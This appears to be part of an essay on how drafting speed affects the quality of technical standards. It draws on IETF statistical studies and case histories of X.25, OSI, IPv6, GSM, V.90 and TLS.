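Broad participation is part of thoroughness. In *Fast Success and Slow Failure*, Mors and Waguespack (2021) tested whether it slows drafting, using 5,250 IETF drafts with at least two authors, first submitted between 1995 and 2003. They compared co-authors from the same organisation with co-authors from different ones, and nearby co-authors with those more than 2,500 miles apart. Neither organisational nor geographic distance had a significant overall effect on how long a draft took to be published or abandoned.

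The overall result concealed two opposite patterns. The table gives their estimates, adjusted for other characteristics of the team and the draft. The times for abandoned drafts include the 180 days that pass before the IETF treats an unrevised draft as expired.

| Co-authors | Chance of publication | Days to publication | Days to abandonment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same organisation | 15.3% | 671 | 390 |
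| Different organisations | 20.9% | 561 | 423 |
| Nearby | 18.2% | 616 | 404 |
| More than 2,500 miles apart | 22.1% | 564 | 429 |

Dispersed teams published more often and sooner, but took longer to give up when they failed. Mors and Waguespack think people accept the trouble of working with distant colleagues only when an idea looks promising, and are then reluctant to drop it. If so, a standards body could not expect to speed up a weak proposal by adding authors from other organisations. The study concerns the people who write a draft, a much smaller group than those who have to agree to it.

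When a draft fails slowly, the people working on it lose time they could have spent on another. Mors and Waguespack illustrate this with two teams that each work on one project at a time for 10,000 days. The dispersed team is about 22 per cent more likely to succeed with any given project, but completes only about 17 per cent more successful projects, because its failures last longer.

Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino (2018), in *Learning When to Quit*, modelled the decision to abandon a proposal. They followed 16,091 proposals first submitted to the IETF between 1996 and 2009, of which 24 per cent led to publication. Almost 40 per cent never went beyond their first version. From the fifth version onward, the chance that a proposal would be abandoned at any given version was below 10 per cent.

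In their model, an idea is either good, meaning that it can eventually win consensus, or bad, meaning that it never will. The authors do not know which. Each revision costs them time and gives a good idea a fixed chance, b, of reaching consensus. If p is the initial chance that the idea is good, then after t revisions without consensus the authors should estimate that chance as

p(1 − b)^t / [1 − p + p(1 − b)^t]

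Ganglmair and colleagues estimate that an idea starts with about a 60 per cent chance of being good, and that each revision of a good idea has about a 17 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that an idea is good therefore falls to 37 per cent after five unsuccessful revisions and 19 per cent after ten. Authors quit when this chance is too low to justify another revision. According to the model, they abandon about two thirds of the good ideas, because revising takes effort and even a published standard may bring them little benefit. "Good" here means only that the IETF would eventually have agreed to publish the idea, not that the standard would have worked well.

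Teams reached consensus faster if they had experienced members or if their proposal attracted more discussion. Consensus was also more likely when the discussion included both commercial and non-commercial participants. In one version of the model, the chance of consensus per revision was 0.35 or more for mixed discussions, compared with 0.18 when none of the emails about a proposal came from commercial addresses and 0.23 when all of them did. Simcoe's finding that delay grows with the commercial share may therefore not apply when that share is low, since some company involvement seems to help.

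In the published version of their paper (2025), Ganglmair and colleagues simulate two policies, a subsidy that makes revisions cheaper and a prize for publication. The subsidy produces more research output, but which policy is better overall depends on how much other people benefit from the work. Neither policy is a time limit. In their 2024 appendix, "deadline" means the maximum number of revisions the model allows, and raising this maximum to 50 barely changed the main estimates.

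Their figures still allow a rough estimate of how many good ideas would miss a real deadline. If each revision gives a good idea a 17 per cent chance of consensus, 39 per cent of good ideas will still lack it after five revisions, 16 per cent after ten and 11 per cent after twelve. New versions appeared about three months apart on average, so twelve revisions take around three years, which is the limit at ISO and IEC. An alternative estimate in the working paper almost doubles that chance, which would leave only about 1 per cent of good ideas without consensus after twelve revisions.

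This calculation assumes that authors never quit voluntarily and that a deadline does not change their behaviour. The bargaining models suggest that it would, because firms with weak proposals may concede as a credible deadline approaches. A deadline might therefore cut off fewer good ideas than these percentages suggest.

### Drafting time and quality

Researchers can date an IETF draft to the day, but they measure a standard's quality much more crudely, for example by counting citations. In earlier versions of his paper, Simcoe found that standards with longer delays attracted more citations, while the unendorsed documents showed no such pattern. Ganglmair and colleagues similarly found that US patents cited an RFC more often if it had gone through more revisions, although each further revision added fewer citations than the one before.

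Longer drafting may have improved these standards, but it is also plausible that engineers are likely to argue for longer over a protocol they expect to be important, and to cite it more often afterwards, even if the debate did not improve the text. Simcoe acknowledges this possibility. The comparison by Ganglmair and colleagues adjusts for year of publication but not for importance. Citations may also be a poor measure of how much a standard is used. According to McQuistin and colleagues, Huitema found that citations did not correlate well with whether people had adopted or deployed an RFC.

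Whether a standard is deployed is closer to what a standards body wants to know. McQuistin and colleagues used a list of 251 RFCs that experts had labelled as widely deployed or not, but had complete records for only 155. An RFC was more likely to be widely deployed if it replaced an earlier one, added value to other protocols, faced no established competitor or required changes only at the two ends of a connection. RFCs that might require changes across the whole internet were less likely to be deployed widely. Neither drafting time (p = 0.34) nor the number of drafts significantly predicted deployment.

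Extra drafting time may still help. Its estimated effect was slightly positive, and a sample of 155 documents is large enough to detect only a fairly strong relationship. The labelled RFCs also date from 2011 or earlier, before drafting times reached their 2020 level. Some of the factors that did predict deployment may have passed by chance. McQuistin and colleagues tested nearly 50 characteristics and treated a p-value of 0.1 or less as significant, a threshold that about five would be expected to meet by chance alone.

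Their result on replacements makes it harder to use rework as a measure of quality. If RFCs that replace earlier ones are especially likely to be in use, many of the texts they replaced were probably successful enough to be worth maintaining. Counting every replaced standard as a failure would misclassify some of the most useful ones.

Even with a perfect measure of quality, comparing quickly and slowly drafted standards could mislead, because hard subjects take longer. Suppose that serious flaws turn up in 10 per cent of simple standards, which take one year to draft, and in 30 per cent of difficult ones, which take three. Slow drafting then appears to triple the risk. But if 50 per cent of the difficult standards would have had serious flaws after only one year of drafting, the two extra years prevented serious flaws in one in five of them. A standard's importance can bias a raw comparison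 in the opposite direction, as it may with citations, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

Abandoned proposals also distort the results, because nobody can observe how well they would have worked. If authors tend to drop weak ideas early, the drafts that survive ten revisions will be better than average even if the revisions improved none of them.

A better test would use delays unrelated to the standard's subject, such as those caused by a slow working group chair or a backlog of reviews. If drafts delayed this way later proved more reliable than similar drafts that were not delayed, the extra time would be a likely cause. However, a draft waiting in a queue gets no additional testing, so researchers would need to record what people did during the delay as well as how long it lasted. A finding that idle time does not help would be weak evidence about the value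 of an extra year of trials.

Deployment would be an incomplete measure of a safety standard's success. A compatibility standard has largely succeeded once products follow it and work together, but a safety standard could fail to prevent harm even if every firm followed it. To judge a safety standard, researchers would need to compare accident records from before and after its adoption, or compare firms that followed it with similar firms that did not.

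## Histories of telecommunications and internet standards

Histories of individual standards can show why engineers hurried and what they left out to finish on time, which the IETF's records of thousands of drafts do not. The table lists five compatibility standards, ranging from a text that a committee settled over a weekend to one that took about eight years. The start dates are approximate because research came before formal drafting in every case.

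| Standard | Purpose | Work began | First approved text | Pressure for speed | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X.25 | Connecting computers to public data networks | About 1974 | 1976 | The next approval meeting was four years away | Revisions in 1980 and 1984 |
| OSI | A complete framework for computer networks | 1977 | 1984 (reference model) | Competition from IBM and telephone companies, but no fixed date | Separate protocols added through the 1980s |
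| IPv6 | Addressing and delivering internet data | 1992 | 1995 | Forecasts that addresses would run out | Revisions in 1998 and 2017 |
| GSM | Digital mobile telephones | 1982 | 1990 (first phase) | Operators had promised to launch in July 1991 | A second phase in the mid-1990s |
| V.90 | Fast dial-up modems | About 1997 | 1998 | Incompatible modems were already on sale | An improved standard, V.92, in 2000 |

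### X.25: objections settled over a weekend

In the early 1970s engineers were learning to send data by packet switching, which cuts a message into blocks, called packets, so that many users can share a line. They disagreed about how the packets should travel. In a datagram network, each packet carries the full address of its destination and travels independently. In a virtual-circuit network, the two computers first set up a connection, and each packet then needs only a short identifying number. Every public network had its own rules for connecting a computer, and according to Datapro's *CCITT X Series* (1992), most manufacturers were reluctant to write software for all of them.

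The telephone administrations agreed on their standards in the International Telegraph and Telephone Consultative Committee (CCITT), a part of the ITU. Its plenary assembly approved new standards only once every four years. A proposal that missed the 1976 assembly would have to wait until 1980, and several countries expected to have networks running long before then.

*An Interview with Rémi Després* (Schafer, 2012) describes how the X.25 standard came about. Després was the main architect of Transpac, the French public network. One night in a Paris café, he and a Canadian engineer, Anton Rybczynski, sketched a compromise between their designs, which their employers adopted. Telenet, an American network company, agreed to it after small changes. Neither the Canadians nor Telenet could vote in the CCITT, so they needed the support of the British Post Office, which accepted virtual circuits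 after a planned European network had chosen the French technology.

The group presented its specification to the CCITT's study group on data networks in March 1976. Many delegations had never seen it and raised objections. Després chaired a meeting that went through these one by one, all Saturday and all Sunday. Two colleagues stayed up on Sunday night to write out clean copies in English and French by hand, and on Monday the study group approved the text unanimously. The plenary assembly confirmed it that autumn. (Després remembered the assembly as taking place in June, so the finer details of an interview given 36 years later need some caution.)

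The weekend followed about five years of work. France had already tested virtual circuits on an experimental network, with computers from IBM and two other manufacturers, and three network operators planned to implement the common text. The deadline shortened the debate over objections much more than it shortened the testing.

The French administration later supplied some of the detail in a much fuller specification of its own for equipment makers. It also built a test node on which they could check their products before Transpac opened in 1978. A telephone monopoly could fill gaps in an international text this way because it controlled the network everyone had to connect to. By 1980, Transpac was exchanging traffic with 18 foreign networks, and its X.25 service lasted until 2012.

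In *X.25 Interface and End-to-End Virtual Circuit Service Characteristics*, Rybczynski (1980) judged that four years of operation had made the specification highly mature. The study group approved a revised version in February 1980. One of the changes looks like rework caused by haste. The 1976 procedure for managing a single link did not fully match the standard that ISO was then completing, so the CCITT had to add a compatible one.

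When the assembly approved X.25 in 1976, the United States asked for a datagram version, and the committee spent the next four years adding one. According to Després, nobody ever implemented it, and the committee dropped it four years later. The addition and removal had little to do with errors in the hurried 1976 text, but anyone counting amendments would count both against it, even though the useless part came from the unhurried revision.

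Engineers still dispute whether X.25 should have used datagrams from the start. Louis Pouzin, who designed the French datagram network Cyclades, accused the telephone monopolies of accepting packet switching only if it looked like their existing technology. Després, defending his own design, replies that lines were expensive and that most packets held only a few characters, so two full addresses in each would have wasted capacity. Cyclades addresses also left room for only about 65,000 customers on one network, and Transpac gained about 100,000 in its first ten years. On either account, the rush of 1976 did not decide the matter, because the CCITT had already rejected a datagram proposal in 1975.

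### OSI and TCP/IP

The rejected proposal came from the International Network Working Group, an association of researchers whose first chairman was the American computer scientist Vint Cerf. The historian Andrew Russell writes in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* (2013) that the CCITT's telephone engineers considered the design risky and untested, and that Cerf then resigned and went to work for ARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department. There he and Robert Kahn developed the internet's basic protocols, TCP/IP, among a small community of contractors. Many of the researchers who remained turned to ISO, which in 1977 accepted a British proposal for a set of standards called Open Systems Interconnection, or OSI.

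OSI's first chairman, Charles Bachman, began with a reference model that divided communication between computers into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top. Committees would then write protocols for each layer. Delegates from ten countries attended the first plenary meeting in 1978, and hundreds of engineers eventually took part. They argued over everything from the basic design to the difference between "will comply" and "should comply". ISO published the reference model in 1984, and standards for individual functions followed over the next several years.

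Work on OSI began rather late, after vested interests had formed, though it is often cited as a standard begun too early, before anyone knew what the market wanted. IBM had launched its own network architecture in 1974, and the telephone companies had adopted X.25 in 1976. Their representatives brought the old dispute over datagrams and virtual circuits to the OSI meetings, and the committees ended it by including options for both, which made OSI larger and more complicated.

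TCP/IP also took years to come into use. Cerf and Kahn published their design in 1974, the Defense Department issued it as a standard in 1980, and ARPA made its contractors switch to it on 1 January 1983. That is nearly nine years from publication to compulsory use on a single network, compared with about seven from the founding of the OSI committee to the reference model. The more important difference is that the internet's engineers had a working network by 1983, while in 1984 OSI's engineers had a plan for writing the remaining standards.

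Most governments nevertheless backed OSI. In a participant's account published by the Internet Hall of Fame (2015), officials in almost every country regarded the internet as a non-standard American technology, and most European governments would not fund research on it. The US government supported both sides. In September 1986 officials began drafting a Government OSI Profile, or GOSIP, to tell federal agencies which OSI protocols to buy. According to *GOSIP Conformance and Interoperation Testing and Registration* (Nightingale, 1991), the profile became mandatory for new networking purchases on 15 August 1990.

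Few OSI products were available to buy. History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action* quotes a 1987 Defense Department memo that still called the OSI protocols experimental because people had so little experience running them. That same year, an industry body set up to promote and test OSI chose TCP/IP for its own internal network because its computer supplier did not yet support OSI. Agencies that needed working networks bought TCP/IP products, and each purchase made a later switch more expensive.

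The mandate lasted less than five years. A federal panel concluded that no single family of protocols could meet all the government's needs, and in May 1995 the Commerce Department removed the requirement to specify OSI. The notice, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), let agencies choose any open, voluntary standard, including those of the IETF. The department withdrew the rest of the profile as obsolete in 1998.

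### Why OSI lost

OSI's own supporters blamed delay at the time. In 1989 one of them, Brian Carpenter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. In 1991 Pouzin wrote that governments and companies always recommended OSI, but people found it quicker and easier to connect different systems with TCP.

Russell emphasises politics in explaining why OSI failed. ISO's rules gave any interested party the right to take part, including companies whose business OSI threatened. He cites John Day, a member of the American delegation, who recalled that IBM's representatives exploited the other delegates' quarrels with great skill. In Russell's view, the commitment to openness ultimately caused the project's failure.

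Dave Crocker, who helped develop the internet's email standards, almost reverses that argument. His *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (2026) recalls that ISO sold OSI's documents and tightly restricted participation, whereas anyone could read and comment on the internet's documents. Another engineer, karl, recalls in *The Great Debate* that his small company considered joining the OSI committees but found the fees suited to firms the size of IBM. These accounts are compatible with the earlier argument if OSI was open to organisations with interests to protect but fairly closed to individual engineers. OSI would then have had the conflicts of a broad committee without much of the outside review.

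Crocker's own explanation is mainly about complexity. He thinks the OSI committees included everything anyone wanted, while the internet's engineers kept to what they could all accept. He traces this partly to a demand for unanimity in OSI. ISO's formal rules do not require unanimity, so his point is better read as a description of how people behaved in the meetings.

In *OSI*, a mailing-list reply to Russell, Noel Chiappa (2013) argues that histories of the standards process miss a simpler explanation. He says TCP/IP had a head start in deployment and so a larger installed base. It was also cheaper, because companies had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards but could implement TCP/IP for free, and ARPA had paid for versions that ran on popular operating systems. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) adds that histories of government research tend to overlook start-up companies such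 as 3Com and Cisco, which explained networking to customers and sold them the equipment.

Slowness, complexity and politics are hard to separate as causes of OSI's loss to TCP/IP because each contributed to the others. Delegates with conflicting interests added options, the options made the standards longer and harder to build, and the delay gave TCP/IP time to acquire users. A quicker OSI might still have lost on price. Neither layered design nor state backing in general explains the result, since both systems had both. But American government money for TCP/IP paid for software that people could use immediately, whereas the OSI mandate required agencies to buy products that suppliers had barely begun to make.

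OSI had some lasting benefits. Russell credits it with training a generation of network engineers, and some of its technology is still used separately. Large internet providers use IS-IS, a routing protocol that began in OSI, and secure websites use certificates in the X.509 format, which the CCITT developed alongside OSI.

### Rough consensus and running code

The internet's engineers summed up their differences with OSI in a motto. David Clark of MIT told an IETF meeting in July 1992 that the engineers rejected kings, presidents and voting, and believed in "rough consensus and running code". Rough consensus requires a group to deal with every serious objection, but not to satisfy every objector. Chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge support without an official count. Running code means that engineers build and test working versions while they write the specification,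 or soon afterwards.

Both parts of the motto affect speed. Under rough consensus, a few determined opponents cannot block a decision indefinitely once the group has answered their arguments. Running code exposes mistakes before many people depend on the design, and it gives users something to adopt. Clark's slides, as reproduced in Bmann Consulting's *Rough Consensus And Running Code*, contrast the advantage of a quick process, which keeps up with reality, with that of a slow one, which leaves time to think.

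The IETF's rough consensus process has not always been quick enough for the people who depend on it. Simcoe (2013), in *Modularity and the Evolution of the Internet*, recounts that Tim Berners-Lee first tried to standardise the web's core protocols at the IETF, but became frustrated that the group had to address every possible technical objection before declaring consensus. In 1994 he founded the World Wide Web Consortium, with a more centralised structure, to go faster. By 2015 IETF insiders were complaining too. Ward (2015), in *Open Standards, Open Source, Open Loop*, wrote that a standard on paper takes two years, while an open-source product that becomes the standard in practice takes one. He wanted the IETF to return to writing code during drafting, which in his experience had produced the best standards. IETF drafts have taken much longer since the 1990s, so the motto "rough consensus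 and running code" evidently does not keep a standards body fast by itself.

### IPv6

Clark's speech came during a revolt over how to replace IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol then in use. IPv4's 32-bit format allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and by the early 1990s engineers could see that this would not be enough. In June 1992 the Internet Activities Board, a small group that oversaw the internet's architecture, proposed basing the next version on CLNP, a datagram protocol from OSI. CLNP already existed and had longer addresses, so adopting it seemed likely to save years. At the IETF meeting in July, hundreds of engineers protested, and the board soon lost its power to approve standards.

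Russell presents this as prejudice against anything from OSI. Crocker, who was on the IETF's steering group at the time, calls that a gross mischaracterisation. In *OSI*, another reply to Russell's article, Crocker (2013) argues that CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning an open comparison, and that engineers were angry because the board chose it before they had finished comparing the candidates. Crocker adds in a further message that CLNP had been doing well on technical merit. Another participant thought the IETF had set its ground rules to exclude CLNP, but Crocker insists that this was not so before the board intervened. If Crocker is right, the board destroyed support for the quickest solution available by cutting the discussion short to save time.

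The IETF then held its comparison, and in 1994 its leaders chose a new design with 128-bit addresses. The first specification of this design, IPv6, appeared in December 1995, about three and a half years after the revolt. In 1994, engineers working on the problem forecast that IPv4 addresses would run out between 2005 and 2011. The central supply lasted until February 2011, so the drafters had more time than many people had feared in 1992.

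The IETF published a revised IPv6 specification in December 1998. It rearranged part of the header, the block of control information at the front of each packet, and more than doubled the smallest packet size that every link must be able to carry. The original text was immature, but correcting it caused little disruption because hardly anyone was using it. A more serious flaw remained until 2007, when the IETF withdrew an optional feature that let a sender dictate a packet's route. An attacker could use this feature to bounce a packet repeatedly between the same two machines until it overloaded the connection. The 2017 revision mostly combined accumulated corrections into one text and made IPv6 a full Internet Standard.

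Adopting IPv6 has taken far longer than drafting it. According to Russell's timeline, IPv6 carried about one per cent of internet traffic in 2013, 18 years after the first specification. By 2025, Google's measurements showed nearly half of its users connecting over IPv6. The first figure is a share of traffic and the second a share of users, so they give only a rough idea of the growth. Many networks still run both IPv4 and IPv6.

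Haste in drafting explains little of the slow adoption of IPv6. A device that has only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, and more drafting time could not have fitted longer addresses into IPv4's 32-bit field. The designers expected networks to run both versions until IPv4 became unnecessary. But a company that added IPv6 in 1996 paid for the work and could reach almost nobody new. Meanwhile, engineers made IPv4 last longer, mainly through network address translation, which lets many devices share one public address. Some critics blame the designers for a weak transition plan. More time might have improved the plan, but companies would still have had no reward for moving first.

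The internet's modular design helps to explain why some standards are easier to rework than others. Simcoe points out that the parts of a modular system meet only at standardised interfaces, so engineers can repair or replace one part without rebuilding the rest. About a fifth of the IETF's standards-track documents since 1990 have upgraded or replaced an earlier one, usually without most users noticing. Interfaces that everyone uses, such as the Internet Protocol, are less flexible because changing them requires a coordinated switch. Modularity therefore contained mistakes in email or web standards, but it offered much less protection when the Internet Protocol's address field proved too short.

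### GSM

In 1982 western Europe's postal and telephone administrations set up a committee, the Groupe Spécial Mobile, to design a common mobile telephone system. Britain, France, West Germany and the Nordic countries were introducing incompatible analogue systems, so a phone from one country generally did not work in another. The committee spent its first few years on requirements and research. In 1986 it tested several rival radio designs side by side in Paris, and early in 1987 most members agreed on a digital design close to the Scandinavian proposals. France and West Germany, which had sponsored other designs, accepted this one a few months later, after their ministers intervened.

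Two commitments in 1987 then made the project hard to abandon. In June the European Community adopted a directive that reserved radio frequencies for the new system. In September network operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum of understanding in Copenhagen, agreeing to buy equipment and open services on 1 July 1991. The drafters had less than four years to turn an outline into thousands of pages of specifications, and manufacturers knew they had customers waiting.

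When the drafters realized they could not finish everything in time, they divided the work into two phases. The first phase, which they froze in 1990, covered telephone calls and a few other services. They left features such as call waiting and caller ID for the second phase, which they completed in the mid-1990s. Phones from the first phase had to keep working on later networks, so the drafters needed to leave room for features they had not yet specified.

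A Finnish operator met the launch date, opening the first commercial GSM network on 1 July 1991. Most of the others had to wait until 1992, largely because there were hardly any approved handsets. The tests that a phone had to pass before sale were not ready, and the operators had planned the network launch better than the supply of handsets. GSM then spread quickly and had reached more than 100 countries by the late 1990s.

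GSM's first complete set of specifications came about eight years after the committee's creation, so it would be misleading to call it a fast standard. For the first five of those years, no one had fixed a launch date. The deadline helped to finish a design that engineers had already compared with its rivals in field tests. If the operators had promised in 1982 to launch in 1986, they would have done so without such tests, and the vested interests of France and West Germany might have produced a standard with several incompatible options.

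GSM's second phase was planned, so it does not count as rework, but GSM also had real faults. For example, a GSM phone could not check whether the network contacting it was genuine, and the next generation of mobile standards added such a check. The weakness came from the designers' assumption about what an attacker could afford to build, so another year of drafting might not have removed it.

Admirers of GSM disagree about how much of its success is due to the standard itself. Governments had reserved the frequencies, and most of the operators were state monopolies that could promise to buy equipment together. Europe's early agreement brought wide compatibility sooner than in the United States, which let its operators choose between digital systems. The American approach fragmented the market but left more room to discover a better technology. It allowed the American company Qualcomm to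 introduce CDMA, a different radio technique that third-generation mobile networks later relied on, even in Europe. Neither outcome is much evidence of how long a committee should spend on a text once governments have decided to have only one.

### V.90

The shortest of the five cases began after the products were on sale. In early 1997 manufacturers introduced two kinds of modem that could receive data over an ordinary telephone line at up to 56 kilobits a second. U.S. Robotics sold one, called x2, and Rockwell and Lucent backed the other, K56flex. Customers got the full speed only if their internet provider used the same technology, and otherwise got a slower connection.

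The modem market stayed divided between x2 and K56flex because internet providers had a reason to choose differently from their competitors. Most people in the industry had expected one design to win quickly, since each new user should have made the leading design more attractive. Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman, in *Coordination vs. Differentiation in a Standards War*, found that a provider was less likely to adopt a technology if more of its competitors had adopted it. For example, if a town had 500 owners of each kind of modem and three providers already supported x2, a fourth that also chose x2 would share 500 customers with the others and might get 125 of them. If it chose K56flex instead, it could get all 500 owners of that type.

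The ITU ended the division with a new standard, V.90, which combined elements of both designs. Its members reached a technical agreement in December 1997, gave the standard preliminary approval in February 1998 and ratified it in September. Manufacturers began selling V.90 modems within weeks of the preliminary approval, and owners of many older modems could convert them with a software update. No serious mistake forced the ITU to replace V.90. Its successor, V.92, followed in 2000 and mainly offered faster uploads and quicker connections.

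Several things besides the ITU's efficiency made this possible. Both sides had working products, so the committee knew the technology worked. The installed base was about a year old and partly upgradable. Sales suffered while buyers waited to see which design would survive, and cable and telephone companies were preparing broadband services that would eventually make all dial-up modems obsolete. In terms of the bargaining models, delay hurt everyone and a compromise reduced the gain from winning outright.

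Even so, the market might not have stayed divided without the ITU. Augereau and colleagues describe their account of why it did so as speculation, and no comparable market continued without an agreement. In a companion paper, *Coordination costs and standard setting*, Greenstein and Rysman argue that the usual picture of a standards war, in which two technologies compete until one takes the whole market, is misleading here. Sales affected the ITU negotiations, and news of the negotiations affected sales. On this reading, the ITU was influencing the market before it had approved anything. A provider that expected an official standard within months, for example, had good reason to delay its purchases.

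### What single histories can show

A well-documented history can show how a deadline or delay affected a standard, because it puts events in order. The March 1976 weekend cannot explain why X.25 lacked datagrams, since the CCITT had already rejected them in 1975. Late drafting alone cannot explain IPv6's slow adoption, since the drafters finished 15 years before addresses ran out. The gap between GSM's first network and its first widely available phones shows quite precisely what the operators had failed to prepare. Statistics on average drafting times could not establish any of these points.

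Histories cannot show how often hurried standards succeed or fail, partly because people tend to write about the most dramatic cases. Suppose 1,000 committees work to tight deadlines, and 50 produce famous successes, 50 produce famous failures and 900 produce ordinary, usable standards. If historians write only about the famous ones, readers will conclude that half of all hurried standards failed, when the true figure is 5 per cent. If people remember triumphs and forget failures, histories could just as easily understate the failure rate. Adding more famous cases would not correct either error. A researcher would have to choose standards before knowing how they turned out, for instance by taking every text that one body approved in a given year.

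The five cases also provide less evidence about speed and thoroughness than five independent cases would. X.25, OSI and IPv6 were part of one long argument about datagrams that involved several of the same people. Cerf's defeat at the CCITT helped to create TCP/IP, and TCP/IP's rivalry with OSI affected how engineers received the plan for its successor. Disappointment with one hurried or obstructed decision changed the conditions for the next.

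Participants in a successful project also have more opportunities to explain it. Russell's work is an example. He later admitted that his 2006 article, *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war*, used OSI mainly as a foil for the internet. After it was published, veterans of OSI contacted him with their side of the story. Day told him that he had missed much of what happened. Russell then interviewed other participants and worked through the archives, and in 2013 he published a different explanation of OSI's failure.

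## Comparisons of fast and slow drafting of the same kind of standard

Engineers have sometimes drafted the same kind of standard twice by different procedures, or two groups have drafted one at about the same time. Comparing these pairs controls for more than studying a single case does, because the standards share a purpose and often an organisation. Most of the useful pairs concern security, where mistakes are easier to count because researchers look for them and publish what they find. These comparisons are imperfect, mainly because whoever drafts second can learn from the first attempt.

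### TLS up to version 1.2

Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts the traffic between a web browser and a website. A connection begins with a handshake, in which the two computers agree on secret keys and the website proves its identity. Netscape released the protocol in 1995 as the Secure Sockets Layer. The IETF took over the protocol in 1996 and issued its first version, TLS 1.0, in 1999. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 followed in 2006 and 2008.

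*An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol* (van der Merwe, 2018) describes the routine behind these versions as "design-release-break-patch". The IETF's working group published a text, researchers attacked it, and the group then changed the next version or issued an interim fix. The description is part of a comparison that van der Merwe first published with Kenneth Paterson in 2016.

The patches often failed. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that a server's error messages revealed whether an encrypted secret had the right format, so an attacker could gradually work out the secret by sending many altered copies. The drafters of TLS 1.0 told servers to continue with a random value instead of reporting the error. Researchers later revived the attack several times by finding subtler leaks. The working group kept the old format instead of adopting a safer one so that new versions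 would work with earlier ones. In TLS 1.1, the group knowingly left a small timing difference that it thought nobody could exploit. Two researchers exploited it in 2013, and the definitive fix took about 500 lines of new code in OpenSSL, a widely used implementation.

Even a sound fix could take years to reach users. Cryptographers had known since 1995 that one way of chaining encrypted blocks was risky, but TLS 1.0 included it. The working group removed it in TLS 1.1, but servers kept supporting TLS 1.0, and in 2011 two hackers used the flaw to steal the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Many sites then switched to a cipher called RC4, which had weaknesses that led to further attacks, and the IETF banned it from TLS in 2015. In February 2018, about 90 per cent of the sites in a large survey still supported TLS 1.0.

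These versions were not especially hurried. The IETF spent about three years on TLS 1.0, which was largely a revision of Netscape's design. Van der Merwe puts more weight on researchers' incentives, since they earned the most credit by breaking a published standard, and on engineers' habit of waiting for a working attack before they replaced a doubtful feature.

### Analysis before release in TLS 1.3

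The TLS 1.3 working group invited researchers to attack its drafts before it published the standard, an order that Van der Merwe calls "design-break-fix-release". The group posted the first draft in April 2014, went through 28 numbered revisions, and published the standard in August 2018.

Cas Cremers, van der Merwe and two colleagues examined draft 10 of TLS 1.3 with Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to defeat a protocol. They assumed that an attacker could not break the encryption itself but could intercept, alter, replay and invent messages. Draft 10 passed, but the researchers found an attack when they added a feature the working group was planning, which let a server ask a client to prove its identity after the handshake.

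An attacker would run one website and connect to another, such as the client's bank. The attacker could exploit the way TLS resumes earlier sessions to make the two connections match closely enough that a signature the client gave to the first site would also be valid for the second. The bank would then treat the attacker as the client. The working group put the fix into draft 11, the first draft to include the feature officially. No server needed an update, because nobody yet depended on the text.

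Another team analysed draft 10 at about the same time and missed this flaw, presumably because the feature was not yet in the official text. Formal analysis covers only what analysts include in the model, so they need to know what the drafters plan to add.

Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, in *TLS 1.3 Draft 21*, published their later models with an annotated copy of the specification. They found that many parts of the handshake met their goals, but that a server could reject a client's certificate without notifying the client, which then could not determine whether it had proved its identity. Other researchers described how an attacker could replay data that a returning client sends in its first message. The working group had never promised to prevent such replays, and wanted the feature because sending data early made connections faster. The group added warnings and let application developers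 decide whether to use it.

Four years of drafting explain only part of this. When the IETF published TLS 1.2 in 2008, an early analysis covered only key exchange without authentication, and Tamarin did not exist. Two more years of drafting then would have provided much less assurance than two years after 2014. The drafters also knew from attacks on earlier versions which features to remove, and they removed many of them in the first few drafts. Some of the later delay had little to do with analysis. Office firewalls and similar equipment rejected TLS 1.3 because it was unfamiliar, so engineers had to make its opening messages look like those of TLS 1.2.

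TLS 1.3 has held up well but not perfectly. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron showed that a device using a key shared in advance could, in some arrangements, connect to itself instead of its partner without detecting the error. Earlier security proofs had left out those arrangements.

Waiting also had a drawback for people who could not adopt the new version soon. In *The Anatomy of a Dysfunctional Standards Body*, Gutmann recounts proposing a safer profile of TLS 1.2 in 2016 for industrial equipment that stays in use for decades. IETF officials asked him to hold it back until TLS 1.3 was finished, and after nine years it was still unpublished. Gutmann is openly hostile to the IETF, so this is one side of the story. But the conflict he describes is plausible, since the engineers who could review an interim repair to TLS 1.2 were busy with TLS 1.3.

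### Deciding which changes need analysis

After TLS 1.3, the working group's chairs set up a Formal Analysis Triage Team, a panel of specialists who advise on whether a proposed change needs formal analysis. A dispute over quantum computers has shown that much still depends on the chairs' judgement.

A large enough quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve method that TLS has mostly used to agree on keys. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a replacement, ML-KEM, whose security rests on hard problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Engineers can use ML-KEM alone or combine it with an elliptic-curve method in a hybrid. To read a recorded conversation protected by a hybrid, an attacker must break both methods.

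Companies deployed the hybrid before its standard was ready. In October 2025, when the working group asked for final comments, Preuß Mattsson (2025) cited data from Cloudflare, a large internet company, in which adoption of ML-KEM periodically reached 50 per cent, nearly all in hybrid form. The IESG (2026), which approves IETF standards, accepted the text in February 2026, and the specification, Kwiatkowski and Stebila's *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (2026), appeared in August.

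ML-KEM on its own was far more contentious. The working group took up the draft in April 2025, and by October the IESG (2025) was answering a second appeal against that decision from the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein. Ivezic (2026) describes the later rounds in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*. A first call for final comments ended in December 2025 without consensus. After a third, in July 2026, the chairs declared rough consensus and put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and recognised experts. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, they declined to publish a further breakdown. The IESG's *Last Call* (2026) then gave the whole IETF until 13 August to comment.

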